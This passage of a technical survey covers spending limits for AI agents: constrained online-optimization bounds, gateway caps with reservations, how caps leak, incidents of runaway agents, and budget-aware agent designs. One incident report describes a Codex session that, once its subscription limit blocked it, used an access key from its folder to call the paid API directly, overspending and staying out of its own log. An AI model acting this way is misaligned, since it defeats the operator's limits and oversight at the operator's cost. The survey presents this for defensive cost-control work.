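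Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, achieve order √T for both regret and overrun in any number of dimensions, with no log T factor. Their agent tracks a point that satisfies every limit so far and plays it one round later, so its overrun is at most proportional to how far the point has just moved. The bound includes a factor of order √(d·log d), which is about 8 for twenty models and a null action. If losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, regret and overrun both fall to order log T. This faster rate doesn't apply to an agent choosing a mixture of models, because its expected reward doesn't curve in this way.

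An operator can also accept more regret in exchange for a smaller overrun. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) covers the case in which the agent mixes N fixed options, such as models. For any β between 0 and 1, regret is of order √(T·ln N) + T^β and the overrun is of order T^(1−β)·ln N, up to logarithms. With 10,000 rounds and β = ¾, T^β is 1,000 and T^(1−β) is 10. Accurate forecasts of losses and limits also help, because the bounds in *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Lekeufack and Jordan, 2024) depend on the prediction errors.

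Keeping overruns as small as possible can reduce the number of tasks an agent solves. If the agent uses only mixtures that would have met every limit so far, it has to keep meeting the strictest one from then on. Suppose the strong model would cost $6 on one task. To keep that task's expected cost within 30 cents, a mixture can call the strong model at most 3.4% of the time. If the agent stays within this share for the rest of the month, it solves about 51% of its tasks instead of 70%. Regret stays small despite this loss because the benchmark is subject to the same restriction.

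### Limits measured with error

The methods above assume that the agent learns its overspend exactly. Aggarwal considers an agent that sees only a noisy reading. Using a mixture of models is enough to create this noise. With p = ½, the expected cost is 30 cents, which equals the limit, but each bill is either 10 or 50 cents. An agent that adds up only the amounts above 30 cents records an average overrun of 10 cents per task, or $1,000 over the month, even though the mixture's expected cost never exceeds the limit.

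Signed readings avoid this bias because the errors cancel. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, keeps a balance that rises with overspending and falls with savings. It resets a negative balance to zero and makes the penalty grow exponentially with the balance. It achieves regret of order √T and budget violation of order √(T·log T).

No rule with √T regret can avoid this logarithm. If a rule guarantees an expected overrun of at most B units, and each reading has an error with standard deviation σ, then its regret in the worst case is at least

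(T/4) · exp(−4B² / (σ²T)).

With 10,000 rounds and a typical error of one unit, guaranteeing a total overrun of at most 50 units implies a worst-case regret of at least 920.

Results are much worse for positive-part limits. One service could have a steady true cost but a meter that errs by 20 cents in either direction, while another has an exact meter but a cost that itself moves by 20 cents either way. The agent would see identical readings from both. It should spend up to the limit in the steady service, but in the other it overruns half the time unless it stays 20 cents below. Aggarwal proves that regret or positive-part violation must then grow in proportion to T in at least one of the services. Even if the errors follow a bell curve and the agent knows their exact distribution, it can't keep both regret and violation below order T^0.99, or T raised to any other power less than 1.

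LEDGER also needs an estimate of how the loss and the overspend would change with the mixture. An agent that sees only the result of the call it made can estimate this by dividing each result by the probability of making that call. The estimates become very erratic if the agent almost never calls one of the models, so it has to keep trying all of them.

### Turning an overrun bound into a strict limit

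An operator who can't accept any overrun of the total can still use these methods by holding back a reserve. If the overrun is at most V, setting the agent's allowance to (B − V)/T per round keeps total spending within B. The tighter limit reduces the benchmark's reward by at most the fraction V/B, because skipping that share of rounds is enough to meet it.

The running example does better, since the agent can switch from strong to cheap calls instead of skipping. A dollar is worth one solved task there, so each dollar of reserve costs one task:

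| Reserve | Tasks the benchmark solves | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 6,950 | 0.7% |
| $460 | 6,540 | 6.6% |
| $1,696 | 5,304 | 24% |

Only the last reserve has a theorem behind it, since the other two leave out the constants.

Without a reserve, the agent would have to stop when the money ran out, as in bandits with knapsacks. If extra calls to the strong model put it on course to overspend by $460, it would stop about 1,330 tasks early and lose about 530 solved tasks. In a month with no overrun, it would lose nothing, while money held in reserve would go unused. A reserve is therefore better when the operator expects most of the overrun to happen.

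The reserve must also cover random variation in costs. A bound on a mixture's expected cost doesn't limit the actual bills, which in the running example vary around their expected total with a standard deviation of about $20. A bound on the average overrun is weaker still, because about half of all months might exceed it. Yu and colleagues give versions of their bounds that hold with any chosen probability, and an operator needs this kind to set a reserve.

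The same accounting helps choose β in the trade-off above. If each unit of reserve reduces reward by about one unit, the total loss is roughly T^β + T^(1−β), which is smallest at β = ½. For 10,000 rounds, the total is 200 at β = ½ and 1,010 at β = ¾. Accepting more regret for a smaller overrun makes sense only if an overrun costs more than the amount overspent, for example because it triggers a penalty fee.

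### Limits at every moment, and budgets that refill

A bound on the whole month's overrun does little to limit the overrun on the first day. The 2024 algorithm of Sinha and Vaze must be given T in advance, and it allows an overrun of order √T·log T at any time, even after 100 tasks. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, let the penalty depend on the number of rounds so far. For every t, regret after t rounds is then of order √t, and the overrun is of order √t with logarithmic factors. This suits an agent whose number of tasks or shutdown time isn't known in advance. The constants are again a problem, since at 10,000 rounds the explicit bound is about nine times the largest overrun possible under the paper's assumptions.

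If the limit never changes, the agent can respect it in every round and still have regret of order √T. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) adds a correction after each learning step that moves the choice back towards the allowed set. The correction's length depends on how far the choice exceeds the limit and how steeply the excess changes. This can't work for limits that change arbitrarily, because the agent learns each new limit only after acting.

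Budgets that refill need a running balance. Let vₜ be the overspend in round t, with savings counted as negative. The amount drawn from the reserve follows

Γₜ = max(0, Γₜ₋₁ + vₜ), starting from Γ₀ = 0.

The last column of the ten-task table was calculated this way. Aggarwal's bound on budget violation limits the peak of Γₜ, so an operator can also use it to decide how large a credit line or battery to provide. Because of the maximum with zero, savings are lost once the reserve is full, as they are under model providers' tokens-per-minute limits. An agent that ends on budget, with a total of zero, can still break such a limit. If it makes five calls to the cheap model and then five to the strong one, it needs a reserve of $1, but if it alternates between the two, it needs only 20 cents.

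### Where averaging is acceptable

Averaging works when later savings make up for an earlier overrun. This is true of a credit line, apart from interest, and of a battery until it is empty. A service that promises to finish 95% of its tasks on time can still meet that target after a bad morning if it finishes enough of them on time in the afternoon, though this doesn't help the customers who waited. Similarly, if an agent uses too much processor time for a minute, other jobs wait and then catch up when it uses less.

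Memory also refills, but its limit has to hold at every moment. A program that needs more memory than the server has may crash, even if memory was unused an hour earlier, so neither a signed total nor a small average protects the server.

Averaging is least suitable for irreversible actions. Suppose the limit is zero disclosures of confidential data and the agent commits at most √T violations over T tasks. It could then leak data 100 times in 10,000 tasks and 1,000 times in a million. The rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the theorem's bound would still be met. Holding part of the allowance in reserve does not help either, because the allowance is already zero. The operator has to block such an action before it happens.

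## Enforcing a fixed cap outside the agent

Some overspending also can't be undone. A small firm may be unable to pay a bill ten times its budget, even if its average overrun shrinks over many months. The methods described so far rely on the agent to carry them out, and a bug, a misleading prompt or a loop of failed retries may prevent it from doing so. Engineers therefore put the limit in separate software that the agent cannot change.

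*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for customers, recommends enforcing limits outside the agent's control loop so that manipulated prompts can't bypass them. Microsoft's TokenOps, which limits what an agent spends on each job, follows the same principle. It enforces those limits without a language model because its developers did not want the agent to decide whether to stop itself.

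A fixed cap enforced outside the agent works from the first task, without a forecast or stable conditions. However, every action that draws on the budget must go through the cap, and an upper limit on how much each action can use must be known before it starts.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from users of 21 open-source agent projects. In a longer list of 110 entries, which includes requests for missing budget features, retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 entries. Khan chose the projects partly because their users had reported cost problems, so the list shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

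### From request to refusal

The usual place for a cap is a gateway, a program that receives the agent's model calls, forwards them to the provider and returns the answers. Let S be the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for calls still running, and B the budget. A strict gateway handles each call in four steps:

1. It works out u, the most that the call could cost.
2. It refuses the call if S + R + u is greater than B.
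3. Otherwise, it adds u to R and forwards the call.
4. When the call ends, it subtracts u from R and adds the actual cost to S. This step is called settlement.

As long as no call costs more than its maximum, S + R can't exceed B, because step 3 raises the sum only when there is room and step 4 doesn't raise it. Spending therefore stays within the budget whatever the agent does.

A call's maximum cost depends on the length of its prompt and the limit on the length of its answer. In the running example, suppose a strong call has a prompt of 20,000 tokens at $5 per million, which costs 10 cents, and usually gets an answer of 16,000 tokens at $25 per million, which costs 40 cents. If the operator allows answers of up to 76,000 tokens, the call could cost $2, so the gateway reserves that amount. The table shows three such calls when $5 of the $3,000 budget is left.

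| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the calls | $2,995.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Call A starts | $2,995.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Call B starts | $2,995.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Gateway refuses call C | $2,995.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Call A ends, having cost 50 cents | $2,995.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Call C tries again and starts | $2,995.50 | $4.00 | $0.50 |

For an agent that makes one call at a time, this is the stopping rule of Braverman and colleagues, and at most $2 of the budget goes unused. Reservations hold more money when many calls run at once. For example, a hundred strong calls would reserve $200 and spend $50.

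Khan measured this cost on real calls. A simple estimate based on the length of the text in bytes reserved four to six times what the calls cost. At six times, a service with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to commit $3,000 a day on a prepaid account to cover $500 of use. An estimator that adjusts to past calls lowered the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Counting tokens brought it close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call.

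### Limits per call, per task and per day

A monthly cap alone would let one faulty task use up the whole month's budget. AWS recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, each task and each day. The cycle limit catches a single loop, the task limit catches many small steps that add up, and the daily limit catches high use that continues across tasks.

In the running example, where spending averages $100 a day, the operator might set caps of $2 per call, $5 per task and $150 per day. A task stuck in a loop then costs at most $5. If an update makes every task loop, the agent stops for the day after 30 tasks, with 95% of the monthly budget left.

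Limits per task are harder to enforce than limits per call because one task may involve several agents, providers and access keys. Microsoft points out that a typical gateway receives separate requests with nothing to show that they belong together. TokenOps attaches the same run number to every call made for a task and counts all the calls against one budget. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, describes budgets set by model, by provider, or by a label that the customer attaches to requests, such as an agent's name. A run number could serve as the label if every call carries it.

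Cloudflare's gateway checks all the relevant limits before it forwards a request. If recorded spending has reached any of them, the gateway returns an error until the period ends, or sends the request to a cheaper model if the customer has set one up. With a fixed daily limit of $150, an agent can spend $150 just before midnight and another $150 just after. Cloudflare also offers rolling periods, which prevent this by always counting the most recent 24 hours.

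To keep a task going, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and shortens the prompt when the task has used about 80% of its budget. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, it shortens the permitted answer or stops the run. After stopping a run, it refuses all further calls until a person resumes the run. AWS similarly recommends that a service slow down when use is high across many tasks and cut off individual tasks that run out of control.

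### Why alerts and rate limits are not caps

A budget alert goes out when recorded spending passes a threshold, after the money has been spent. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS's budget tool uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so even an automatic response to an alert can come a day late. Microsoft gives the same warning about financial budgets on Azure, its cloud service.

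Suppose a faulty agent keeps 20 strong calls running at a time, each lasting 30 seconds and costing 50 cents. It spends $1,200 an hour and uses up the $3,000 budget in two and a half hours. By the time the operator receives a day-old spending figure, the agent has spent up to $28,800.

A rate limit caps the speed of use, not the total. A limit of ten calls a minute would slow this agent's spending to $300 an hour, which is still $7,200 a day. With a rate limit alone, the operator could keep strong calls within $3,000 a month only by allowing one every seven minutes, which would make the agent too slow for any busy period.

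Microsoft's Azure gateway can also enforce a total number of tokens per day, month or year. This is a real cap, but the spending it allows depends on the mix of prompt and answer tokens. At the prices above, 100 million tokens cost $500 if they are all in prompts and $2,500 if they are all in answers. A limit on steps has the same weakness, since a step with long reasoning can cost many times as much as a short one.

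AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* ranks companies on a five-level scale by how they control agents' spending. Companies at the lowest level discover overspending from the monthly bill. Those at the second level have account budgets and simple alerts, and those at the third have limits that software enforces automatically.

### How caps leak

Many gateways do not reserve money before a call. They compare the budget with the cost of completed calls, which leaves out calls still in progress. Cloudflare acknowledges that this can let a burst of simultaneous requests briefly exceed its limit.

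The size of the overrun is easy to bound. If a gateway admits calls as long as recorded spending is below the budget, then

overrun < n × u,

where n is the number of calls that have started but are not yet in the records, and u is the most that one call can cost. Suppose that the records show $2,999.90 and the agent starts 200 strong calls at once. The gateway admits them all. At the usual 50 cents each, they bring the total to $3,099.90, and if every answer ran to its full length, the overrun would be $399.90. An agent that makes one call at a time could overrun by no more than $2. With reservations, the gateway would have refused all 200 calls, because 10 cents does not cover the maximum cost of even one.

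The same formula applies when billing is delayed. If costs take a day to appear, n is the number of calls the agent makes in a day, or 57,600 for the faulty agent above.

Reservations only work if all parts of the system use the same total. Microsoft's developers found this out when they tested TokenOps with two agents that shared a task and a budget of $2. Each agent ran in its own process with its own counter, so each could spend the full $2 without failing a check. They fixed the bug by moving the count into one shared ledger. Azure's gateways have a similar weakness. Each gateway keeps its own counters, so a customer whose calls go through three gateways could in principle use three times the quota.

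Even a shared total can fail if two agents read it at the same moment. Both may find $2 left and reserve it, and the second reservation overwrites the first. To prevent this, the program must lock the total while checking and updating it. In Khan's test of a task split among several agents, a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, while one with a lock never did. Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust that makes the mistake impossible, because the compiler rejects any program that uses the same piece of budget twice. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

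Checking a shared total takes time when agents run on different machines. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total and corrects it after each call, which is faster but allows small overruns. Its strict setting checks the shared ledger before every call.

Spending can also exceed a cap if a call costs more than its supposed maximum. Reasoning models write hidden working notes before they answer, and Khan reports that providers charge for these notes even though the limit on answer length does not cover them. Operators have to limit the reasoning through the provider's settings, and Khan treats the gateway's cap as only a backup for such models.

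### Signed authorisations for purchases

An agent that buys goods or services from other companies needs a different mechanism, because the payment does not go through a model gateway. One solution is an authorisation that states what the agent may buy, the highest price and an expiry date, which the buyer signs with a private cryptographic key. The agent passes the authorisation to the seller, and the payment company checks the signature before releasing any money. If the agent changes a limit of $200 to $2,000, the signature no longer matches and the payment fails.

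Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed authorisations called mandates. For purchases made while the buyer is away, the buyer can sign conditions in advance, including a price limit.

Purchases are in one respect easier to cap than model calls, because the seller states the price before the agent pays. But a limit on each purchase does not limit the total. If the agent shows the same $200 authorisation to two shops, it could spend $400 unless one party, such as the card issuer, tracks how much of the authorisation has been used. The same problem arises when two agents keep separate counters.

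A prepaid balance is a simpler cap, as long as it does not refill automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, the head of a software company, set up an account that charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. He later discovered that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000.

### Three runaway agents in 2026

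In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. Lan Tian, a network engineer, documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). According to InfoQ, the agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, then repeatedly applied the same set-up instructions, which created duplicates. A day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

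A cap on model calls would not have prevented this, because the money went on servers. Starting a server also has no maximum cost, since the charges continue until someone turns it off. The operator could have set a rule blocking expensive server types for the agent's account. Alerts triggered by new servers, which AWS logs within minutes, would also have worked better than alerts triggered by their cost.

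In July, a developer who posts as dev112 divided a large image-analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer's report, *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), describes how one session used up its subscription allowance and then wrote programs that called OpenAI's paid service directly, using an access key from a file in its working folder. It made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost about $453. The account had a monthly spending limit of $600, but the bill came to $812.47.

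The subscription allowance blocked further work, but it covered only one of the two ways the agent could spend. The developer had not forbidden the other, and says that the $600 limit behaved like a notification. The calls did not appear in the agent's own log because separate programs made them. A gateway can't prevent this kind of spending if the agent can read a key that works without the gateway. The operator has to keep such keys out of the agent's reach or give each key its own enforced budget.

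The largest loss comes from a report by Google's security company Mandiant, covered by Pogorelec (2026) in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill (2026) in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial company had an agent correct discrepancies in its accounts. A formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty value, and the agent kept trying to fix it. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. At an average of about $3.30 per call, a limit of $100 per task would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, while a billing alert a day later would have come too late to prevent the loss.

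### Using the money well beneath a cap

A cap prevents ruinous spending, but it doesn't measure whether the agent spends the money well. Microsoft acknowledges this in both of its accounts, and adds in the one on TokenOps that a cost limit doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the running example, an agent that always calls the strong model stays within a $3,000 cap but solves far fewer tasks than the best mixture.

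A cap can also stop useful work halfway. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 900 cost 50 cents each, 90 difficult ones cost $3 each, and 10 loop forever. The agent solves every task it finishes.

| Cap per task | Total spent | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $550 | 900 |
| $3 | $750 | 990 |

The lower cap wastes $90 on difficult tasks that the agent never finishes. It is still the better choice if a dollar would solve one task elsewhere, because the higher cap spends another $200 to solve 90 more tasks. The higher cap is better if a dollar would solve fewer than 0.45 tasks elsewhere. The right cap per task therefore depends on how many tasks a dollar would solve elsewhere, and setting a cap does not help to find that number.

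Besides wasting money, stopping a task can do other harm, such as leaving a database half updated. An operator can reduce this risk by reserving enough money for the agent to save its work or reverse unfinished changes. Because of the risk, Microsoft's developers treat stopping as a last resort. In their own test of 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents without controls to 1.4 cents, and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. These figures don't measure how many answers were right, so some of the savings may have come from lower-quality answers.

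The best reply to the objection is that an operator can use both methods. The agent learns a price and uses it to decide which calls are worthwhile, while separate software checks that each call fits the remaining budget. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (Wong, 2026) develops this combination for a service that sells access to language models. Its algorithm scores the options and updates the price much as in the second section, but it sets a slightly lower spending target to leave a margin and chooses only among options whose maximum use fits the remaining budget.

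The agent's plan has to use average costs, and the cap has to use maximum costs. Suppose a cheap call usually costs 10 cents but could cost 40, and a strong one usually costs 50 cents but could cost $2. If the agent planned its month as if every call cost the maximum, it would make 7,500 cheap calls, solve 3,750 tasks and leave $2,250 unspent. If it planned with average costs, it could solve close to 7,000 tasks, and the cap would interfere only when the budget had nearly run out.

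Wong's algorithm can also start from forecasts of each option's revenue and cost. If every forecast is within ε of the truth, regret is of order

√T + (1 + Λ) · min(Tε, √(JT)),

leaving out logarithms and the loss from the safety margin. Λ is the highest price that the algorithm may set, and J is the number of combinations of task type and option. With 10,000 tasks, two types and two models, √(JT) is 200. Forecasts accurate to within one percentage point reduce that term to 100, while forecasts that could be off by five points do not improve the bound.

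In a simulation with artificial data and large forecast errors, the algorithm earned 94.8% of what it could have earned with full knowledge of the averages. A version that never corrected its forecasts earned 90.8%, and one that learned without forecasts earned 82.5%. When the errors were small, never correcting the forecasts could earn slightly more, because trying out other options costs money.

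## Letting the agent manage its own budget

An outside cap responds only to charges, so it treats an agent that is one test away from finishing a repair the same as one that keeps repeating a failed edit. The argument for self-management is that the agent can tell these cases apart. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent has information about what drives its costs, such as which files it would explore and which tools it would call. A separate predictor would have to reconstruct this information.

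Human estimates of how long a task will take are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will need. Bai and colleagues compared the token use of eight models on 500 real software issues with experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need. About 7% of the issues rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated over an hour.

An agent has inside knowledge of only its current task, which limits the argument that the operator should show it the budget and let it plan. It knows no more than anyone else about future tasks, so an agent with $3,000 for 10,000 tasks still needs a price or a spending plan to decide how much to spend on the current one. Most tests of self-management avoid this problem by giving each task its own budget.

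### Showing the agent what is left

The simplest method is to add the remaining budget to the agent's prompt. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study largely from Google, tested this on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Its Budget Tracker first gives the agent brief advice on how to behave at different budget levels. After every tool response, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain, along with an instruction to make the best use of them.

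With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web questions, from 12.6% to 14.6%. The next table shows the results at lower limits. The last column is the cost per question divided by the share of correct answers.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches per question | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
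| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100, stopping when it concluded that it had found an answer or was stuck. With the tracker and a limit of ten, the agent was as accurate as the agent without it was with a limit of 100, for about a third less money. But when both had a limit of ten, the agent with the tracker spent more overall and slightly more per correct answer. The tracker helped mainly by getting the agent to use calls it would otherwise have left unused, so it suits an operator who has already set the money aside better than one who hopes to save some.

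The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS, in which the budget also guides planning and checking. The agent keeps a checklist that includes failed steps, so it doesn't repeat them. It checks each candidate answer against every condition in the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues the same line of search or tries another. With 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, about twice as many as the plain agent. Much of the gain came from using the leftover budget for new attempts after the first accepted answer. When BATS stopped at that answer, it scored 18.7%, and without the self-check it scored 15.4%.

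### Checking a plan against its expected cost

If the budget is just a number in the prompt, the model has to do all the forecasting itself. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) add a planner called INTENT that forecasts the cost of the agent's plan. They doubt that a price per unit of budget is enough within a single task, because pricing methods treat each call's value as independent, whereas a tool call is valuable mainly for what it lets the agent do next.

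INTENT handles each paid call in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A separate model, trained on records of past tool use, simulates a successful result. The agent continues from there to an answer, which reveals the rest of its plan.
3. For each call k in the plan, the planner estimates the probability pₖ that the result will give the agent what it wants. It then divides the price cₖ by pₖ, because an agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/pₖ attempts on average.
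4. The planner allows the proposed call if the agent can afford it and γ · Σ cₖ/pₖ is no more than the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the call and returns the simulated plan and its probabilities, so that the agent can revise it.

The factor γ sets the degree of caution. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent has 50 units left. It plans to buy premium data for 30 units, with a 90% chance of success, and then run a search for 10 units, with a 50% chance. The listed prices total 40, but the expected cost is 30/0.9 + 10/0.5 ≈ 53, so INTENT blocks the purchase. If the agent switches to a database that costs 15 units and works 60% of the time, the expected cost falls to 45 and the plan can go ahead.

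Liu, Tian and colleagues tested the method on 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools priced at random between 5 and 50. They counted a task as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cost information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
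| Prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
| BATS, budget enforced | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

Showing the agents their costs helped considerably, but they still overspent on 32.8% and 12.4% of tasks. INTENT never overspent, but only because it blocks calls the agent can't afford.

The test favours INTENT in two ways. Tool prices are random, so a cheap tool is as likely to be good as an expensive one, which is rarely true in real markets. The budget also covers only tool calls, although INTENT used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no cost information. Where tools are cheap compared with model calls, the planning could cost more than it saves.

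### Searching more narrowly as the budget shrinks

A third method puts the remaining budget directly into the search procedure. The system of Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, keeps a tree of partly explored lines of inquiry. After each step, a language model scores how much the step added, since models tend to be overconfident when they rate their own position outright. The program then chooses which branch to extend, with probability proportional to

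V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's score and r is the share of the budget that remains. If tool calls and tokens have separate budgets, r is the smaller share.

If two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the better one 67% of the time when the whole budget is left, 80% when half is left, and 99.9% when a tenth is left. The agent therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the highest-scoring branch towards the end.

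Li and colleagues tested the method on questions that require facts from several documents. Using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and five tool calls per question, the method answered 33.8% correctly. A standard method, which makes several independent attempts and takes the majority answer, needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. With ten calls, the full method scored 38.8%, compared with 30.9% without the budget exponent, so the shift in behaviour itself improves accuracy.

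They also prove that the search reaches an answer with probability at least 1 − ε after

(K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p

steps. K is the number of good steps needed, and p is the lowest probability of choosing the right branch at any step. With K = 5, ε = 0.05 and p = 1/20, that is about 330 steps, far more than any budget in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't promise that the answer is right.

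### Predicting the cost before starting

These methods require at least a rough estimate of how much of the budget the remaining work will use. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to inspect a software project and predict their own token use before attempting a repair. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

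Part of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent may work through the same issue very differently each time. The most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and up to thirty times as much.

Another difficulty is that the model rereads the conversation at every call. According to *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a step that adds g tokens to the conversation adds n × g tokens to later input if n calls follow. An agent that opens a 10,000-token log with 20 calls still to make adds 200,000 tokens to its later input. Providers give a large discount on repeated text, but rereading was still the largest part of the bill in Bai and colleagues' closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

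### Estimating again at every step

An agent may be better at judging whether its budget is enough once it has done some of the work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN*. They recorded agents at work, then replayed each record, stopping after each step except the last. At each stop, they asked the same model either to give a range for the remaining cost or to declare the task impossible within the budget.

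The experiments used four environments. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens. Search-R1 consists of questions that need several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. SWE-bench consists of real software issues. Warehouse simulates 24 weeks of a supply chain with limits on money, time and storage. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model made 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where it made 64.

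The models that solved the most tasks were not always the best estimators. On Search-R1, Opus solved 75.8% of the tasks, but its ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet solved 71.1%, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time. Overall, Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35 between success rate and the accuracy of the ranges, and the same figure for success rate and the ability to predict whether a run will succeed. Warehouse has no success rate, but the published results for the other fifteen pairs of model and environment give a correlation of roughly 0.45 on either measure, which is still weak.

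In all twenty pairs, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Warnings became common only in the last fifth of the run.

### Stopping a run early

Ending a run after a late warning can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending each run the first time the model classified its task as impossible.

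| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per estimate on successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The share of tasks solved would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't account for the resources used to ask for an estimate at every step. On Search-R1, the savings were close to zero because the runs were short. No agent acted on its own estimates, so the figures don't show how a live agent would respond to them.

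As with a cap per task, whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what the saved money can do elsewhere. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks at 50 cents each and 400 fail. If stopping early halves the spending on failed runs, it saves $100, and if it also lowers the success rate by three percentage points, it loses 30 solved tasks. Stopping early is then worthwhile if a dollar solves more than 0.3 tasks elsewhere. For a single run, the price λ gives a similar rule, which is to continue if the chance of success is greater than λ times the remaining cost. If λ is one solved task per dollar, a run that needs another 40 cents should continue only if its chance of success is above 40%. An agent that underestimates costs and recognises failure late will get both sides of this comparison wrong, and both errors will favour continuing.

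Training corrected some of these errors. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban by showing it correct estimates. Its accuracy in predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. It was less accurate at estimating cost ranges. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good estimates, its ranges contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. After similar training, the figure was 56.7% on Search-R1, 78.5% for Warehouse costs and zero on SWE-bench. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their score in another, so an operator would probably have to train the estimator on the kind of work its own agents do.

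### Forecasts from outside the agent

All five models in BAGEN now have successors, which may estimate better. In a September 2026 study, Ouyang and colleagues asked agents running on six models, including GPT-5.4, for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The ranges contained it for 52.7% of runs at the start and 77.0% of the time once a run was under way, so the agents were still overconfident even when they could revise their estimates.

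The same study suggests that a program outside the agent can also estimate what remains. TokenCast, a small statistical program, observes a run and predicts its token use from signs such as the length of the last prompt, the number of items left on the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. For GPT-5.4 on software issues, its average error partway through a run was 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the agent's own estimate. Its 90% ranges contained the actual token use 91.2% of the time at that stage. It makes no extra model calls and needs about 33 milliseconds of computing per run.

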